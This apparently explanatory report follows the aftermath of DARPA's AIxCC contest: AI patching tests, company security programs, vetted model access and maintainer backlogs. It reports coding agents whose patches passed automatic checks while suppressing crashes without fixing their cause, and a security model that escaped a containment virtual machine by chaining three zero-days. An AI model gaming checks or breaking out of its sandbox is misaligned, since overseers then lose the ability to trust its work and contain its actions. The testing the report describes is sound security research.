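The finalists used models from 2024 and 2025, which their makers have since replaced. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the patching test in February 2026 with ten combinations of coding agent and model. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot, and the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents ran with their default settings and received the code, the proof of vulnerability and the crash log.

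The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, and the weakest about 36. Claude Code had patched 33 in an earlier test, with a model at least a generation older. All seven finalists together had patched 43, but they had to find the flaws first. The comparison with the earlier test may understate the progress, because that result pooled three runs and each newer combination had only one. However, some of the answers had become public before the newer test, and the newer models may have trained on them. For example, curl's lead developer had written publicly about the flaws planted in curl.

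Newer models still produced patches that passed the automatic checks but were wrong. Even for the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed were wrong. The team read all 630 patches and found 145 such cases. The most common fault was changing what the program normally does, followed by suppressing the crash without removing its cause. For a variant of a known flaw in the logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous feature to certain protocols when they should have disabled it.

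The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent. The clearest improvement came from replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Microsoft's Copilot often did slightly better than a company's own agent running the same model, but the gap was usually a few patches, too small to mean much after one run. In the AIxCC study, Taesoo Kim and two others who worked on the test give Microsoft as an affiliation.

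When Team Atlanta had GPT-5.3 Codex choose among patches from several agents, the result matched or beat the best single agent in the group. Three candidates were usually enough, and more raised the cost without a reliable gain. Specialized designs have continued to improve. *Prism* (2026) reports that the Atlantis agent of the same name fixed 77 of 92 flaws from AIxCC, at least 27 percentage points more than the systems it was compared with. The agent fixed 13 of 21 flaws where the crash report did not include the place that needed fixing.

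## How the companies have presented themselves on cyber defense

Three of the four companies explained on the contest's website why they had joined. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, predicted that LLMs would "unlock vulnerability discovery" in ways never possible before. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said that Google already used AI to detect intruders on its networks and to keep phishing out of Gmail, and wanted to support further research. Microsoft's David Weston said that his company was combining AI with threat intelligence, the information it collects about attackers.

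Only Clinton's reason matched what the contestants had to do. Hansen and Weston wrote mainly about detecting attackers, which was not part of the contest. None of the three mentioned patches, although a patch could earn three times as many points as a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

OpenAI does not seem to have published a reason for taking part. It had started a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, two months before DARPA announced the contest. OpenAI offered grants in steps of $10,000, refused offensive projects and suggested automatic patching as one topic. SecurityWeek reported that the program later funded 28 research projects. OpenAI wanted AI to benefit defenders "first and most", and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same justification for much larger programs in 2026.

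### Microsoft and Team Atlanta

Microsoft has the closest documented link to AIxCC, because it hired some of the winners. Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader, joined around the start of 2026 with several teammates. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Kim said the attraction was Microsoft's code, both in its own products, such as Windows, and in the huge collection on GitHub. Kim did not mention Microsoft's role as a contest partner, so it is unclear whether the partnership helped with the hiring.

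At Microsoft, the group built MDASH, a system that searches code for flaws. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), which announced the system in May, says the company built it around lessons from AIxCC, especially how much engineering LLMs need before they can do professional security work. Kim said AIxCC had influenced "every single activity" of the team at Microsoft.

Some of those lessons came from heavy use of another partner's models. Kim said Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model during the contest. The team's systems read about 4 billion tokens in the scored round, so nearly all of this use came during development. If OpenAI's credits paid for some of it, OpenAI helped train a team that now works for Microsoft.

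MDASH has more than 100 specialized agents, many of which look for one narrow type of flaw. Other agents then debate each suspected flaw. One plays the developer, who may object that the program is behaving as documented, and another plays an attacker. The system then tries to build an input that triggers the flaw, much like a PoV in AIxCC. Kim said a general model still catches more than half of the bugs, though these tend to be shallow.

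Microsoft reported that MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical. MDASH also found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. On CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, it scored 88.45%, about five points above the next system. CyberGym gives each system a description of the flaw, so the score measures how well MDASH can reproduce flaws rather than discover them.

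Microsoft concluded that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model. That conclusion suits its business of selling access to other companies' models, but Microsoft did get its CyberGym score with models that anyone could use. By contrast, in Team Atlanta's own patching test in February 2026, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, though that test used ordinary coding agents and did not involve finding flaws.

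In June, Microsoft (2026) presented MDASH to software developers as a product that works with its Defender security tools. Microsoft later added its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. That model, combined with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, raised the CyberGym score to 96%, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft*.

### Google

Google has acknowledged a smaller influence from the contest. Its agent Big Sleep looks for unknown flaws in real software. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's security research group, developed it from an earlier Google project. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) says that Team Atlanta's discovery of a bug in SQLite during AIxCC inspired Google's team to test the agent on the same program. Big Sleep found a more serious memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before it reached an official release.

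In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. Google said CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had reviewed each one. That work began before the AIxCC final, and Google does not seem to have named the contest as an influence.

### OpenAI and Trail of Bits

OpenAI has funded Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up. In April 2026 it committed $10 million in credits through its grant program. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Trail of Bits among the first four recipients. In June the two companies launched Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits engineers help open-source projects use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws.

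The two companies' announcements, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), do not mention AIxCC. Trail of Bits has worked with open-source projects for more than a decade, so OpenAI could well have chosen the firm without the contest. The link between the companies is documented, but there is no evidence that AIxCC led to it.

The program also relies on people far more than AIxCC did. Engineers ask the maintainers where help would be most useful, then direct the models, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and check the severity before they report anything. They often also write the patch. In the first week, they worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Some of these added tests or security tools instead of fixing flaws.

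The models still did a lot on their own. Trail of Bits reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, built a complete fuzzing setup for a heavily reviewed C library in less than a day. The firm estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

### Anthropic

No public statement connects Anthropic's later work to AIxCC. In August 2025, the month of the AIxCC awards, Anthropic described how Claude had done in seven other security contests that year. In PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, it came 297th out of 10,460 teams. It solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest between AI systems and people, but none in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. At an event for technology companies, it was fourth after an hour and finished 39th.

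Those results came from Claude competing with tools that Anthropic's researchers had given it. In AIxCC, Anthropic was only a supplier, and other teams built systems around Claude. Anthropic presented its results with a warning that automated attacks on simple flaws would probably make defense harder in the near term.

Eight months later, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Google and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The announcement mentions DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge but not AIxCC, which Anthropic had supported.

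### Larger gifts, restricted models

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, nearly 300 times the $350,000 it gave for the AIxCC final. It also donated $4 million to open-source organizations. OpenAI's $10 million was about 29 times its AIxCC gift.

Higher prices account for part of Anthropic's increase. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. These prices are more than eight times those of the Claude Sonnet models that the leading AIxCC teams used, so the increase measured in tokens was closer to 35 times. Credits also presumably cost the company less than their list price.

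AIxCC teams used models available to any paying customer, but were constrained by money and usage limits. By contrast, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest security models to users they had vetted.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced its vetting program in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Users verify their identity, and those who want more powerful or permissive models face stricter checks and monitoring. In one example from OpenAI, a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw. The model writes a working demonstration if the user is verified; otherwise, it refuses and offers a tool for detecting vulnerable versions.

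Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) criticized the idea of limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. The difference narrowed in October, when Anthropic opened a program that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access.

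Both approaches exclude some defenders. Developer Simon Willison welcomed Project Glasswing and its funding, but called the restricted release bad news for people who were not trusted partners. A university team that wanted to repeat AIxCC with the strongest models would now need a company's approval as well as funding.

### Did the companies buy publicity cheaply?

A company that contributed $350,000 in credits could appear beside DARPA as a partner in national cyber defense. The AIxCC website stated that naming the companies was not a government endorsement, so the organizers seem to have foreseen that people might misread the partnership.

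But most of the companies have made little use of their connection to AIxCC. Anthropic and OpenAI left it out of the announcements of their main security programs in 2026. Microsoft, which announced no LLM credits for the final, has used the contest in its marketing more than the others have. It introduced its new staff as members of the team, Team Atlanta, that "won the $29.5 million DARPA AI Cyber Challenge". That figure was the prize money for the whole contest, and Team Atlanta received only part of it.

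The objection applies better to the programs of 2026, when the companies had more to gain. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, a press article from June, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI used the launch to report that GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Free credits can also turn participants into paying customers. The programs may still be useful, but these incentives are a reason to judge them by the number of flaws fixed rather than the number found.

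### The same skills serve attackers

The companies mainly argue that capable models will spread whatever any one company does, and that defenders who get them first can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Kim makes the related argument that developers can search a program for flaws before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release, and he thinks defenders might win for the first time.

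Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft warning of models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model to everyone. In its April plan, OpenAI acknowledged that criminals already used AI to write malware and improve phishing.

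Tests support these warnings. Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within a computer that developers use to contain agents. It escaped three times, the third time by finding three zero-days and combining them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on the project, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Because the attacks were simulations and Anthropic had restricted access to the model, the result does not show what attackers could do at the time.

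Vetting is supposed to keep these abilities from attackers, but it cannot stop other developers from building similar models. At best it gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they repair flaws before it ends. On CyberGym that head start was short. Microsoft reported its 88.45% score with generally available models five weeks after Project Glasswing began. CyberGym does not test whole attacks, so Anthropic may have kept a longer lead in other skills.

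### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

DARPA had expected this problem. One speaker on its podcast said that patching "is where we really change the game", and the contest's scoring rewarded it accordingly. Reviewing and releasing patches is now the slow part in real projects, but in the contest the organizers judged the patches and no volunteer had to find time for that work.

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update that month and from a copy of its dashboard on a security mailing list, Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, Anthropic (2026).

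| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the May figures. He welcomed the discoveries but found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust.

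Anthropic had given three explanations in its May update. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded. Several had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The 90-day period no longer explains much, because by November more than five months had passed since Anthropic reported the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of them. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the maximum share may be somewhat higher, but many of the later patches must have been for newer reports.

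About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security data company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's published records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also recalled that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

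Anthropic does not seem to have answered Garrity directly. It reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. A finding can therefore count as correct and still be of no use to the person who receives it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

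Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that, to reduce the burden, it generally has a human researcher confirm each finding before reporting it, includes a suggested patch when it has one, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. But the dashboard shows that Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without a check by an outside firm. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

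Patch the Planet addresses the shortage by paying for experts' time. Trail of Bits reported eight problems to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, who fixed them all within hours. Maintainers quoted on the program's website praise the accuracy of the reports, and one calls them "light-years ahead of the typical AI slop". Trail of Bits selected these comments, but some of the maintainers still describe a backlog. One has hundreds of bug reports to act on, and another expects the findings to take a while to get through.

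The program's running total shows the same difficulty. Trail of Bits has reported 2,055 issues across 72 projects. Even with engineers assigned to write patches, it lists finished ones for only 679 issues, about a third. Maintainers have accepted 472, or 23% of the issues reported. That is a higher rate than Anthropic's 12%, though the two programs count different things.

Companies that control their own code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. The argument for giving defenders the best models first is therefore stronger for companies with paid security staff than for the volunteer-run open-source projects that AIxCC was meant to protect.
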